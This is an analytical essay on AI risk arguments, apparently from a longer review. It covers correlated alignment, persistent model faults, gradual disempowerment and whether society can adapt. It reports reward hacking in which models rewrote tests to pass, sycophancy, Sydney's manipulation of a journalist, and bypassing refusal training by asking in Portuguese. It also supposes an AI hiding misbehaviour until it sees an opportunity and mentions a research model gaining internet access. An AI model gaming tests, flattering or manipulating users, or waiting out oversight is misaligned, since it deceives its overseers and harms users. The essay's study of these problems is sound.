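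Correlation does more harm when people are relying on some AIs to protect them from others. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, there is a 10 percent chance that it is aligned. If a large number coexist, about a tenth should be aligned, and those could act as humanity's advocates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that many superintelligences would be safer than one, although wars between them might kill people. But the argument works only if each AI's chance of being aligned is largely independent of whether the others are. If they all came from one base model, there might be a 90 percent chance that humanity had no advocates.

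### Whether developers fixed known faults

The argument for trial and error assumes that developers remove the faults they find. Its supporters often cite Sydney, the 2023 persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to break up a journalist's marriage. In September 2025, Collier wrote that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and that overtly hostile behaviour like Sydney's was vanishingly rare.

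Other faults have lasted longer. Companies trained early chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese. A participant in the discussion of Harms's essay also cites reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by rewriting the tests its code is supposed to pass. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 all did this in serious ways. The companies knew about the problem beforehand but couldn't fix it before releasing the models. By late 2025 reward hacking had become less common.

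Collier thinks companies could have solved reward hacking but gave it a low priority. If so, the cause was incentives more than technique, though the next release would have the problem either way. The participant who raised reward hacking was less sure that present techniques are enough. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 described unwanted behaviours that, in this participant's view, the company could only patch, partly because it didn't know what caused them.

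Developers may not know what causes even a familiar fault. Many researchers believe that models flatter users because people rate flattering answers more highly during training. According to a MIRI researcher who has studied the problem, Sharma and colleagues tested this explanation in 2023 and got mixed results. When they used a model of people's preferences to select answers, only one of three forms of flattery increased. Two of the three increased during further training with rewards, but flattery was already substantial when that training began. A developer could make a model flatter people less without knowing whether the same cause would produce some other fault later.

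The Hugging Face incident fits this pattern. OpenAI had trained the agents not to manipulate people, and that training still worked in an unfamiliar situation, but it had not taught them the more general lesson behind that boundary.

Developers have therefore become fairly good at reducing specific visible faults, but are much worse at preventing related ones. In terms of the twenty releases, this looks more like a flaw that keeps returning than one removed for good. Nobody can compile a similar record for hidden faults, which matter most to the argument about a critical try.

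### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control even if they caught every dangerous flaw in every AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen even if no AI tried to seize power. In their view, Binder's worry about governments that no longer need taxpayers or soldiers also applies to economies and cultures, which serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to work and to produce and pass on ideas.

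Suppose a company replaces most of its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. Its former workers can no longer strike, and they have less money to spend, so other companies pay less attention to what they want. The government collects more of its taxes from AI companies and pays more attention to those companies. People increasingly get their news, entertainment and friendship from AIs, and those AIs may influence what people think of the change. Each AI does what its owner asked, and each decision makes sense to whoever made it, but together these decisions leave most people with very little influence.

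Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes could reinforce one another until people could no longer reverse them. Aligning any one AI would not prevent this, because no single AI causes it. The result resembles the commenter's story about enhanced humans, except that ordinary people end up unable to protect themselves.

The point of no return could also come long before anyone noticed that people had lost control. In the discussion of Harms's essay, one participant estimated that more than 10 percent of the value of America's largest listed companies depended on AI, so banning further development would probably cause a market crash. Another pointed out that this had not been true five years earlier. Stopping becomes more expensive as people depend more on AI, even if each new system is safe.

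It is less clear why people would keep making these choices if they had capable and loyal AI advisers. Voters could ask their AIs what was happening and how to stop it, and could tax AI companies while they still had political power. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that knowing about a problem is not enough if every company or country that holds back loses to one that doesn't. This argument is convincing for international competition, but less so within a democracy, which can impose the same rules on all its companies. People in countries without fair elections would have fewer ways to protect themselves.

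### Whether society can adapt

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to have time to adjust. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which had large effects but took decades to have them. After a better method is invented, somebody has to turn it into a useful product, and organisations have to learn how to use it and change how they work. Factories, for example, got little benefit from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them.

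Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. An extremely capable AI might still have little influence unless people gave it access to important systems. They expect companies to demand evidence that an AI works reliably in less important jobs before trusting it with more important ones. More human work would then be supervising AI. They mainly recommend that society become more resilient, meaning better at absorbing and recovering from many kinds of failure, rather than concentrate on preventing one catastrophic AI.

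Evidence from the wider economy mostly supports their argument, since most executives surveyed have so far seen no effect from AI on their firms. But an AI company that uses its own models for research, as Anthropic does, doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy. A good record in less important jobs is also weaker evidence for an AI than for ordinary software, because an AI that was waiting for an opportunity to misbehave would also have a good record. Their argument therefore answers fears about a rapid transformation of society better than fears about a software loop inside a laboratory.

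Time to adapt helps only if people use it. Kraus criticises the book for a story in which Sable causes a plague that lasts for years and nobody suspects an AI. He expects job losses, scams and autonomous weapons to alarm the public well before superintelligence, and thinks this could lead governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity doesn't respond well to shocks. Harms adds that developers already see a steady trickle of warning signs, but none has been blatant enough to make most companies change course.

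A participant in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* uses the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 to show that a safety system can fail all at once. Rubber seals that had become too cold let hot gas escape, which destroyed the vehicle. But engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, and the night before the launch, some argued against flying in the cold, so NASA had a warning in time to act on it and launched anyway.

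OpenAI paused some of its work after a research model gained internet access in September 2026, so a visible failure can lead a company to act quickly. Gradual disempowerment might never produce a failure like that, because companies would keep replacing people with AI that worked.
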